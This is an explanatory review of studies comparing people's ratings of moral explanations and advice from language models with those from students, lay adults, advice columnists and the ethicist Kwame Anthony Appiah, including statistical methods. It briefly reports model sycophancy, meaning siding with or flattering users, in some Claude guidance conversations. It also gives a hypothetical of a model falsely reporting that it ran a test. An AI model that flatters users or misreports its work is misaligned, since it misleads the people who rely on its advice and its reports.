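# How people rate moral advice from language models against advice from human experts and laypeople

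## What do these studies compare, and how do they measure it?

Since 2023, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have run experiments in which people judge moral texts written by a language model alongside moral texts written by humans. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. The best-known experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since surpassed these, so a result for GPT-4 is only weak evidence about its successors.

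These studies use two kinds of text. A *moral explanation* is a short text on why an action is or is not wrong, such as three sentences on why nobody should rob a passer-by. *Moral advice* tells a person facing a dilemma what they should do and why, for example whether to report a colleague or lend money to a brother who never pays it back. Advice is harder to write because the writer has to weigh one person's circumstances and commit to a recommendation.

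People already bring such dilemmas to chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed about 38,000 of those (6%) as requests for guidance on what the user should do in their own life. Ethics was one of nine topics and not among the four largest. That probably undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about forgiving an unfaithful husband, for example, would presumably be filed under relationships. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adult internet users have social or emotional dealings with AI. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people.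 That is about one in seven US adult internet users.

People turn to chatbots for moral advice mostly for practical reasons. Chatbots answer immediately, at any hour and in private, and Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) add in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that they do not seem to judge. Some of Claude's users told it that they could not reach or afford a professional. In two surveys totaling 695 US adults, Zheng and colleagues also found that people who often sought moral advice elsewhere sought it more often from chatbots too, which suggests that these people use chatbots alongside other sources of advice.

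### From Turing's game to a moral test

The experiments descend from a thought experiment by the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

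Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and faulty arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and lose the game for it. Turing called this objection very strong, but set it aside because it would not matter if some machine did manage to play well. A machine may have to make mistakes to pass for human, as one of his sample exchanges illustrates, whether or not he intended it to. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits half a minute and answers 105,621, but the right sum is 105,721.

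Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) adapted Turing's game to ethics. In their *moral Turing test*, the conversation is restricted to morality, and a machine passes if judges cannot tell its answers to moral questions from a human's. The test can be run without first settling which ethical theory is true. But the problem Turing noticed with arithmetic is worse here, because a machine might consistently act better than a person would, and judges would then identify it every time and fail it for its merits. So they proposed a *comparative moral Turing test*, in which judges say whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges find its moral answers at least as good as the human's.

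*Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) gives a further reason for the change. A machine that is indistinguishable from people may be as fallible as they are, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it reasonable to demand more of a machine.

Current experiments are narrower than either proposal. Allen, Varner and Zinser intended the comparative test to use descriptions of what the human and the machine had actually done, without clues to which was which. Researchers now usually ask people to judge written answers, which is far easier to arrange but leaves out conduct. Most raters also read one finished text, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask follow-up questions. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran versions of both tests on GPT-4. The model passed the comparative test and failed the original, the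 combination that had prompted the comparative test.

### How the experiments differ

Whether a model's advice is rated better than a human's depends partly on which humans it is compared with. Researchers have used answers from students, ordinary adults, newspaper advice columnists and professional ethicists. A model could easily outscore a student who writes three sentences for a questionnaire but trail a columnist who drafts a page for publication, because the two bring different amounts of skill and care. The result also depends on how researchers select the answers. They can use the best of many human answers or a random one, and the model's first reply or one picked from ten. Aharoni and colleagues, for instance, used the highest-ranking student passages and GPT-4's first reply, which gives the humans an advantage.

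Either lay raters or expert raters may judge the advice. A *lay rater* has no training in ethics, and researchers usually find lay raters through paid online panels. An *expert rater* has professional training in ethics, like a moral philosopher, or long experience giving ethical guidance, like a member of the clergy. Lay raters resemble the people who consult chatbots, while expert raters should be quicker to notice a bad argument or a missing consideration.

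Raters can score each answer separately or choose between two answers side by side, and the two methods can give very different impressions of the same texts. Suppose 100 raters score answers from 0 to 100, and each gives the model's answer 71 and the human's 70. The scores are nearly equal, but all 100 raters would pick the model's answer in a side-by-side choice. A lopsided preference can therefore reflect a tiny difference in quality if most raters agree on which answer is better. Separate scores can hide a real difference, because raters use the scale differently from one another and many give mostly high scores. Some researchers who use side-by-side choice add a "no preference" button so that indifferent raters don't have to pick a winner.

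Finally, researchers must decide whether to tell raters who or what wrote the answers they score or choose between. Withholding this information is called *blind rating*, and revealing it is called *disclosure*. Disclosure could lower a model's ratings through *algorithm aversion*, the preference for a human source over an algorithm even when the algorithm's output is as good or better. To measure the effect of the label by itself, a researcher has to show the same text to two groups, telling one that a human wrote it and the other that AI did. If the labels are always truthful, the text changes along with the label, so researchers can't tell which one affected the ratings.

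Many researchers also ask raters to guess whether a human or a model wrote each text, a task known as *source identification*. This task has to come after the blind ratings, because the question reveals that a model is involved.

### Reading the numbers

Three statistical tools come up repeatedly. The figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

*Cohen's d* expresses the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Say the model's answers average 5.2 on a seven-point scale, the human answers average 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.2. Then

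d = (5.2 − 4.6) / 1.2 = 0.5.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random score for a model answer will be higher than a random score for a human answer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

When the same people rate both answers, some researchers calculate the effect size d by dividing the gap between the average scores by the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two scores. This is often smaller than the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which makes d larger. If it is 0.8, a gap of 0.6 points gives a d of 0.75. A reader comparing d across two experiments should first check that both used the same kind of standard deviation.

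Researchers also use d to compare an average with a fixed point. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.38, or 0.62 below the midpoint of 3. The standard deviation was 1.22, so d was −0.51, which indicates moderate reluctance.

An *odds ratio* is better suited to choices than to scores. If 75% of blind raters choose the model's answer, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. If 60% choose it when they know its source, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio between the blind and labelled conditions is 3 / 1.5 = 2, and a ratio of 1 would mean the label made no difference. In this example, blind raters are 1.25 times as likely to choose the model (75% against 60%), not twice as likely, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common.

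*Random effects* account for similarities among judgements that share a rater or a dilemma. Suppose 300 raters each score the model's answer and the human's answer to the same 10 dilemmas, which yields 3,000 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because some raters mark generously and some dilemmas happen to suit the model. Say the model leads by 2 points on three dilemmas and by nothing on the other seven, for an average lead of 0.6. An analyst who treats all the comparisons as independent might report a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, which makes the lead look decisive. But the whole lead comes from three dilemmas, and another set of ten might include only one like them, or five, which would make the average lead 0.2 or 1.0.

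An analysis with random effects treats the raters and dilemmas as samples from larger populations, and estimates how much results vary from one rater or dilemma to the next. In this example the margin of error grows to about 0.7, so the true average lead could be zero. To reduce it, the researchers would need more dilemmas; another thousand raters would hardly help. Giving each dilemma its own baseline score only allows for the fact that some dilemmas draw higher marks than others, whoever wrote the answer. To support a claim about dilemmas outside the experiment, the analyst also has to let the size of the language model's lead vary from one dilemma to the next.

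### Rated highly, correct, aligned

Even a large and well-estimated lead answers only one of three questions that reports of these experiments often merge.

*Perceived quality* is how good raters say an answer is, for example how moral, trustworthy or useful. Nearly all the experiments measure it, and so do opinion polls. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, released one such poll in October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, most of the adults who had consulted AI about their personal lives or relationships thought it had helped them more than friends or relatives did. They may be right, but the poll recorded only their impressions and could not show whether their friends would have given them better advice.

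*Correctness* is whether advice is right by some standard other than the raters' own impression. Such a standard is hard to find. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs as Oracles* that many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a relationship, have no universally agreed answer and depend on the user's values and on information nobody yet has. Researchers can instead use the judgment of a separate group of people, agreement among ethicists, or how things turn out for the person who followed the advice.

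*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' moral judgements with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The match between the two declines significantly as people disagree more among themselves. When people are divided, a model's departure from the majority is weak evidence of a mistake, so majority opinion is least useful as a standard on the dilemmas where people most want help.

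Still, some advice is wrong by almost anyone's standard. It may misstate the law, overlook a person the decision will hurt, or accept one side of a quarrel as the whole story. Accepting one side is a common form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Using an automated classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A user who is told that the other person is entirely to blame may well rate the reply highly, so perceived quality can differ from correctness.

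*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour, including when it acts on its own, fits the intentions and values it is meant to serve. It concerns everything the system does, while a rating covers a single text. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm make a related distinction between ethical reasoning, which a machine would need to pass a moral Turing test, and ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between self-interest and ethics. Raters who see only a model's admirable paragraph on honesty cannot tell whether the same model, working unsupervised on a programming job, would falsely report that it had run a test.

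## Do people rate a model's moral explanations above those of ordinary people?

When people do not know who wrote the texts, they tend to rate a model's moral explanations modestly above those of ordinary people. The most detailed evidence comes from Aharoni and colleagues, who had US adults compare GPT-4's explanations with those of university students in a blind rating.

### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

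The explanations covered ten short scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule. Five were *moral transgressions*, which usually harm someone and which people condemn even if the authorities permit them. In one, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs; in others, somebody shoots a dog or hits a pizza boy. The other five were *conventional transgressions*, which only break a custom, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

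The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who wrote a few sentences on why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained screeners checked that each answer had at least 150 characters, answered the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also recorded how much they agreed with it and how good they thought it was. The researchers kept the highest-ranking answer for each scenario.

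The researchers gave GPT-4 the same question. Its replies were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to answer directly in no more than 600 characters, and they kept its first reply each time. Its explanations still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way.

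The explanations of the robbery illustrate the difference. Both condemn it, but the student's focuses more on the victim as a person, while GPT-4's appeals to moral principles. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber threatened the victim's life, violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and fed a cycle of addiction and harm.

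The raters came from an online panel and matched the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 completed the survey, the number given in the paper's abstract. The researchers then dropped 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks, so the results are based on 286 people.

Each rater saw all ten pairs side by side, without labels, and answered ten questions about each pair by choosing response A, response B or "no preference". Raters judged which response they agreed with more, and which response or responder was more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent, fair, compassionate, rational, biased or emotional, or seemed the better person. The researchers scored "biased" and "emotional" in reverse, so a response scored higher when raters found it less biased or less emotional.

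The blinding worked. After the ratings, the researchers asked who the raters thought had written the texts. They offered high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students and "some other source", which raters could specify. Just over half (153) said undergraduates, and only seven suspected an AI. Almost everyone, then, was judging which of two people had written the better answer. (Once the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half of the texts, the raters picked out GPT-4's more often than chance would allow.)

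A rater's score for each question is the number of pairs, out of ten, in which they chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. Scores run from +10 (GPT-4 every time) to −10 (the student every time), and 0 means the rater chose each equally often. (The paper uses the opposite signs.) In the table below, d is the average score divided by its standard deviation; for intelligence that is 2.96 / 2.63 = 1.13. The last column converts the average into the share of choices that would have gone to GPT-4 if nobody had pressed "no preference".

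| Question | Average lead for GPT-4 (−10 to +10) | d | GPT-4's share of choices, if nobody abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 1.13 | 65% |
| More rational | 2.40 | 0.86 | 62% |
| Agree with more | 2.10 | 0.74 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 0.67 | 58% |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 0.45 | 56% |
| Better person | 1.08 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | 0.11 | 52% |
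| Less biased | 0.21 | 0.11 | 51% |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 0.00 | 50% |

GPT-4 led reliably on the first seven questions but not on the last three. Its lead on bias had a p-value of 0.046, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But ten tests at that threshold have a good chance of producing at least one false positive, so Aharoni and colleagues divided the threshold by ten and required a p-value below 0.005.

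The relative size of GPT-4's leads matters more than the number of questions it won. Its largest leads were on intelligence and rationality. Its leads on virtue and on being the better person were less than half as large as its lead on intelligence, so raters saw a clearer advantage in how intelligent its explanations were than in how moral they were. The ten questions are also not independent evidence. Raters who favoured GPT-4 on one tended to favour it on the others (the answers had a reliability coefficient of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect consistency), so a general impression of quality probably influenced every answer.

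Although GPT-4 and the students tied on compassion, individual scores varied as widely as they did on agreement. Some raters found GPT-4 clearly more compassionate, and about as many found the students clearly more compassionate. Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4's overall profile, high on reason but not on warmth, to that of psychopaths, who "know the words but not the music". The analogy is strained on this evidence, because GPT-4 did no worse on compassion than the best answers from 68 students.

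### A consistent preference, but not a large one

For their main test, the researchers averaged each rater's ten scores into one measure of overall quality. They report a large effect (r = 0.64), but the median rater scored only 1.4 in GPT-4's favour on the scale from −10 to +10. These results are compatible because they measure different things.

The median score of 1.4 means that the rater chose GPT-4's explanation 1.4 more times than the student's per ten pairs, averaged over ten questions. A rater with that score who never pressed "no preference" would have favored GPT-4 by 5.7 to 4.3, and one who abstained on four of the ten pairs would have favored it by 3.7 to 2.3. Each rater gave 100 answers, so a typical rater who never abstained would have chosen GPT-4 57 times and the students 43 times.

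The r comes from a *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which suits scores that do not follow a bell curve. The researchers set aside raters with a score of exactly zero and ranked the rest by how far they leaned, in either direction. They then added up the ranks on each side. If raters had no general preference, the two sums would be about equal. In fact the raters who leaned towards the students held only about an eighth of the total. The test turns this imbalance into a z-score, here 10.88, and r is the z-score divided by the square root of the number of raters:

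r = 10.88 / √286 = 0.64.

An r above 0.5 is large by convention. But r mostly reflects how consistently people lean one way, so it can be high even when each person leans only a little. For example, if 90 out of 100 raters chose the model's explanation in six pairs out of ten and the other 10 chose it in four, r would be 0.8, although every rater was within one choice of an even split.

The large effect in Aharoni and colleagues means that most people favoured GPT-4, but the median shows that they typically did not favour it by much. A reader told only that people rated GPT-4 "superior" to humans, with a large effect, would probably assume that raters chose it nearly every time.

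The lead also depended on the kind of transgression. On a scale from −5 to +5, GPT-4's median lead was 0.9 across the five moral scenarios and 0.4 across the five conventional ones. (The paper prints these medians as 90 and 40, evidently without their decimal points.) Without abstentions, these scores correspond to choosing GPT-4's answer 59% and 54% of the time. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 justified its moral verdicts more impartially and with more nuance than the students did. Disagreement over verdicts may also have played a part. Everyone condemns armed robbery, so raters could compare the reasons alone. But people disagree about whether it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt to the office, and a rater who sees nothing wrong with it might reject a well-argued answer that condemns it.

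Using only the best student answers gave the humans an advantage, but its size depended on how the answers were selected. Two screeners chose them partly by whether they agreed with them, and the 286 members of the public may not have shared their preferences. The students also wrote only a few sentences per scenario on a form, and might have written much better answers if something had depended on them.

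Length and wording may also explain some of the lead. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style.

The small number of scenarios also limits the finding, because the analysis treats the ten pairs as fixed. Another 286 Americans would very likely prefer GPT-4 on the same pairs, but the result might change with ten new scenarios or with different GPT-4 replies to the original ones.

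### GPT-3.5 against the general public

Students in a philosophy course are not typical of the public, and they might write better or worse than other people. The first of two studies by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, dealt with this by taking the human explanations from a representative sample of Americans. (The second study set GPT-4o against a newspaper's ethics columnist.)

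According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by other participants and by GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, without knowing that an AI had written some of them. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often. The Decoder calls the differences small and gives no figures. If "small" has its conventional meaning, a Cohen's d of about 0.2, a random explanation from GPT-3.5-turbo would be rated above a random human one about 56% of the time.

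The two studies make up for each other's weaknesses. The students in the GPT-4 study might have been poor writers, but GPT-3.5-turbo also did better than members of the general public. The public might have answered carelessly, but GPT-4 also did better than hand-picked answers. The studies came from different research teams and used different models and human writers, and both found a modest lead for the model. Together they make it fairly certain that by 2023 or 2024 language models could write short moral explanations that Americans who didn't know the source found at least as good as those ordinary people write for a survey. That is enough to pass the comparative moral Turing test against ordinary people.

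The lay explanations in the study of GPT-4 were a low bar, partly because their writers had little reason to try and partly because the questions were easy, covering obvious wrongs such as armed robbery. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) used dilemmas, and in its first experiment all six models did as well as hand-picked lay answers or better. But those scenarios already picked out the morally relevant facts. In a second experiment, the researchers buried such facts among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at identifying them.

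### Harder dilemmas and live conversations

The model's advantage is less consistent when people disagree about the verdict. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 ordinary people and two older GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Each answer gave a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification. Another 153 people read the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The rating was not blind, because participants were also guessing the source.

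Overall, readers did not prefer the human answers, but the result varied with the type of scenario:

- In scenarios with no moral stakes, readers agreed more with the humans (d = 0.58).
- In *impersonal* dilemmas, there was no reliable difference. The standard example is the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one.
- In *personal* dilemmas, readers agreed more with the models (d = 0.49). Here the standard example is the footbridge problem, where the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a bridge.

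The lead on personal dilemmas came mainly from davinci-003 (d = 0.67). For davinci-002 it was smaller and not statistically reliable.

Models may have an advantage on the hardest dilemmas because of their verdicts rather than better reasoning. The human writers were divided over the personal dilemmas, while Davinci-003 answered far more uniformly and was less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Garcia and colleagues raise the possibility that newer models learn to give the socially accepted answer. If most readers also object to pushing a man off a bridge, a model that always refuses will get more agreement than a group of people who sometimes accept, even if its reasons are no better than theirs. The experiment measured agreement with the verdict and the justification together, so it cannot separate the two.

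The same mechanism could have helped the models in the other studies. When most people hold one view on a question, a writer who reliably expresses it will please more readers than a randomly chosen person, who will sometimes express another. This raises the writer's ratings but has little to do with the quality of the explanation.

These models are all old now, and each text is a single answer. The more recent *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral advice in live chats. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was.

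Participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 well above the human advisers for trustworthiness (d = 0.92) and quality of advice (d = 0.89). They also found it more sycophantic (d = 0.63). The amounts they gave did not differ reliably between the two groups. Only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed they had, but the gaps in trustworthiness and quality remained when the researchers looked at those people alone.

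These gaps look much wider than the "small" differences The Decoder describes for GPT-3.5-turbo, even though participants knew when they were talking to a machine. This is probably partly because the model is better and partly because the human advisers put in little effort. The advisers came from the same paid panel as the people they advised and wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT-5.5. They were also much less likely to share facts about the charity or give any reason for their recommendations.

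## Do people rate a model's advice above that of columnists and ethicists?

Advice columnists should be harder to outdo than people who write a few sentences for a survey, since columnists give advice for a living and publish it under their own names. Three research teams have compared OpenAI's models with columnists in blind ratings. Lay raters clearly preferred GPT-4 to a mix of general advice columnists. One team found a slight lead for GPT-4o over Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist, and another found GPT-4 roughly level with him.

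### Ten advice columns

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) used 50 "social dilemmas", five picked at random from each of ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Ask a Manager, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. Only The Ethicist specialises in moral questions, so the result is mostly about advice on getting along with other people, which overlaps with moral advice but is broader.

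In June 2023 the researchers gave each question to GPT-4 in a fresh chat, told it only to respond, and kept its first reply. They deleted phrases that revealed who had written an answer, such as "I am a chatbot" and "I am an advice columnist". They were most interested in empathy. Earlier researchers had found that people rated GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions above doctors' answers, but the doctors had written only about 50 words each and were not trying to console anyone, whereas advice columnists usually are.

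The 404 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read one question with both answers, unlabelled, and chose which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was simply better. Most chose GPT-4's answer on each quality, with shares of about 70% to 85%, according to The Decoder.

GPT-4 had written twice as much as the columnists, 281 words on average against 142, and a longer answer has more room to be complete. So Howe and colleagues ran the survey again with 401 people, after telling GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had. Its answers now averaged 143 words, and it still won on all five counts. The paper gives the exact shares only as bars in a chart, but the test statistics allow a reader to work them out. With 400 usable raters, a share p gives

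t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / 399).

For "better", t was 10.2, so the share p was about 73%. The same calculation gives 77% for "more complete", 75% for "more balanced", 74% for "more helpful" and 69% for "more empathetic". These shares are a little lower than those in the first survey, so length may have helped GPT-4 somewhat, but most of the preference remained without that help.

About eight people judged each dilemma in each survey. The analysis of the first survey treated the dilemmas as a random effect, so the language model's advantage should carry over to other questions from the same columns. The researchers planned to do the same in the second survey, but they dropped the random effect after their software warned that the fit was nearly "singular". This usually means the estimated variation between dilemmas is close to zero, in which case dropping the random effect changes little.

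Participants had to pick one answer each time, so the 73% shows how many people leaned towards GPT-4 and not how far.

Near the end of each survey, the researchers revealed that a computer had written one of the two answers, without saying which. They then asked participants who should answer a social dilemma of their own if the whole exchange had to be in writing. In the first survey 77% wanted a human, and in the second 85% did. Most of these people had just picked the computer's answer as the more empathetic one without knowing it. Howe and colleagues think more of them might have accepted a computer if they had known. In The Conversation, an outlet where academics write for the public, the researchers suggest that people may consider a machine incapable of empathy because it feels nothing. On that view, people seeking help with their own problems care who answers as well as what the answer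 contains, and a blind comparison of texts measures only their response to the content.

### A philosopher's column

Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and has written The Ethicist since 2015. Comparing a model's moral advice with his is a harder test than comparing it with an etiquette columnist's.

In their second study, Dillion and colleagues compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas, using 900 US raters who did not know that some of the advice came from an AI. According to The Decoder, raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but saw no reliable difference in nuance. Dillion and colleagues describe the lead as slight. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive words than Appiah did, which the researchers think partly explains its lead.

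Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, got a different result from a pilot study they ran in September and October 2023. They used 20 dilemmas published in The Ethicist between May and August 2023, too late to be in GPT-4's training data. In one, a man whose wife lives in an institution asks whether he may start a new relationship. In another, a young couple who fear climate change ask whether they should have children. Others are lighter, such as the letter from four friends with two Taylor Swift tickets.

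*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an early write-up of the pilot, includes the instructions given to GPT-4. Terwiesch and Meincke told it that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions in the first person, in three or four long paragraphs, and showed it one of Appiah's replies to a different letter as a style example. They revised the instructions until GPT-4's replies matched Appiah's in length and layout (an average of 323 words against his 343), but did not revise them to improve the advice. They used one GPT-4 reply for each dilemma.

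One letter came from a 44-year-old man who has never told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, that a trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 replied that the secret damaged trust. It acknowledged that he might have wanted to be loved for himself, but pointed out that his spouse might have worked less if they had known about the money. This is the best point in the reply because it identifies how the secret harmed his spouse. The reply also included filler, such as a reminder that money does not buy happiness. It ended by encouraging him to confess but gave no advice on how to do it.

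Three panels judged the advice without knowing who wrote it. There were 100 lay raters from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 69 MBA students from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Of the 18 experts invited (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 17 responded. Some raters in each panel saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness to the letter writer from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers and had to choose the more useful one.

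| Panel | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Direct choices made | GPT-4's share of choices | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 5.05 | 5.06 | 517 | 59.6% | 53% to 68% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |

The average scores come from the 2023 write-up, whose rater counts differ slightly from those in the final paper. The intervals are the final paper's statistical estimates, converted from odds to shares.

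When raters scored the advice separately, the scores were almost identical in every panel. When they chose directly, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time overall, with an interval from 50% to 64%, so the preference only just reached statistical significance. Only the lay panel showed a reliable preference on its own.

The expert panel in Meincke and colleagues' pilot was too small to establish, as they say it did, that experts judge the model's advice to be as valuable as the human expert's. Eleven experts made all 110 choices, and the other six did the scoring. The interval for the share of choices favoring GPT-4 runs from 34% to 75%, so experts might prefer Appiah's advice two times out of three or GPT-4's three times out of four. The results do make an overwhelming preference for Appiah unlikely.

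Terwiesch and Meincke recruited the experts mainly through their own networks and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The group included no clergy from outside Christianity and Judaism. The researchers looked mostly for academics outside the United States, to avoid regular readers of the column. They describe these academics as experts in ethics and decision-making, so some may study how people decide rather than what people ought to do.

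### Why one study found a tie and the other a win

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a small one. In the pilot's separate scores, GPT-4 led by an estimated d = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.16 (Appiah better) to 0.30 (GPT-4 better). That interval includes a small lead of d = 0.2. Dillion and colleagues had 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, while the pilot had fewer than 100 people scoring answers to 20 dilemmas, so the larger study could detect a slight lead that the pilot would probably miss.

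The 57% win in the pilot's direct choices is consistent with this. If scores are normally distributed, that share corresponds to a d of about 0.25, which is also inside the interval. The true gap may well be smaller, since people comparing two answers side by side can show a clear preference even when the difference is slight.

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that the team had used both methods for this reason. The team would have reported a win for the model if it had collected only choices, and a tie if it had collected only scores.

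The models also wrote under different conditions. In the pilot, GPT-4 imitated Appiah's manner and length, so it could gain little from a more appealing style of its own. GPT-4o wrote more positively than Appiah, so it had more scope to gain from its style. It was also a newer model, and some of the dilemmas Dillion and colleagues used may have been in its training data. Any one of these differences could explain a slight lead, and the two studies differ in all of them.

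Howe and colleagues' lay raters chose GPT-4's answer as better 73% of the time, while the Wharton team's chose it as more useful 60% of the time. Both studies used GPT-4 and forced choices, and Howe's second survey controlled for length. The most likely reason for the gap is that the columnists differed. Those in Howe's study wrote 142 words on average, and Appiah wrote more than twice as many, which lets him consider more sides of a problem. Howe's GPT-4 may also have done better because it wrote in its default style. The data are too limited to show which mattered more, because only five of the 50 questions came from The Ethicist, and about 40 people per survey judged those.

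Laypeople's preference for GPT-4's advice over Appiah's may also be smaller than it appeared in the pilot. When the same team later tested the effect of labels on 642 new participants, those who saw no labels chose GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of cases.

### Appiah's explanation

Appiah wrote to the Wharton team after the pilot. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton in 2026 that Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its broad training, which led it to a "cultural average." Terwiesch agrees with this explanation.

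Davinci-003 may have led on personal dilemmas because it reliably gave the verdict most readers shared, which fits the idea of a cultural average. Terwiesch and Meincke add that developers train models on human feedback. People compare a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. This probably discourages controversial statements and rewards agreeable ones. It also trains the model extensively on something very close to the experimenters' task, writing the answer that a reader will pick over another.

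Averaging the scores also favours safe advice. Suppose ten raters all give one answer 5 out of 7, while another answer gets 7 from five of them and 1 from the other five, for an average of 4. The safe answer ranks higher, although half the raters gave the other one the top score for usefulness. Terwiesch and Meincke think that somebody with a dilemma might be better off with the second kind of advice, or with several conflicting answers, because ignoring a bad suggestion does almost no harm.

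Appiah gives advice that divides readers. *The Bourgeois Morality of ‘The Ethicist’* (2024), a hostile essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, criticizes him for telling one reader that it would be right to report a couple to the immigration authorities for marrying only to obtain citizenship, and another that stealing from companies with bad employment practices is still wrong. Many raters would mark down either answer because of its verdict, whatever they thought of the reasoning.

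But the pilot's scores offer little support for the idea that Appiah lost points by being controversial. If his advice had divided raters more than GPT-4's, his scores should have been more spread out. Among lay raters the standard deviation was 1.46 for Appiah and 1.49 for GPT-4, and in the other two panels GPT-4's scores were also very slightly more spread out. This is a crude check, since the spread also reflects differences between dilemmas and between raters. Taking a clear position may even have helped Appiah. In the labelling experiment, reading the answers made participants less inclined to choose the AI on four dilemmas, including one about moving strangers' unattended beach gear. On those four, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

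The effect of persuasiveness on ratings is harder to check. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* (2024), Terwiesch says that a skilled persuader can also persuade people that the advice itself is good. Raters in all three studies judged substance and delivery together. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's style made the two sound more alike, but not equally persuasive.

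### Can quick ratings overrule a philosopher?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of big claims about AI, told Scientific American that he doubts the ratings. He said an evaluator who is reading "quickly and not giving it much thought" may have trouble accepting advice that Appiah has considered long and earnestly. Marcus sees no reason to trust the average opinion of online workers over Appiah's judgement.

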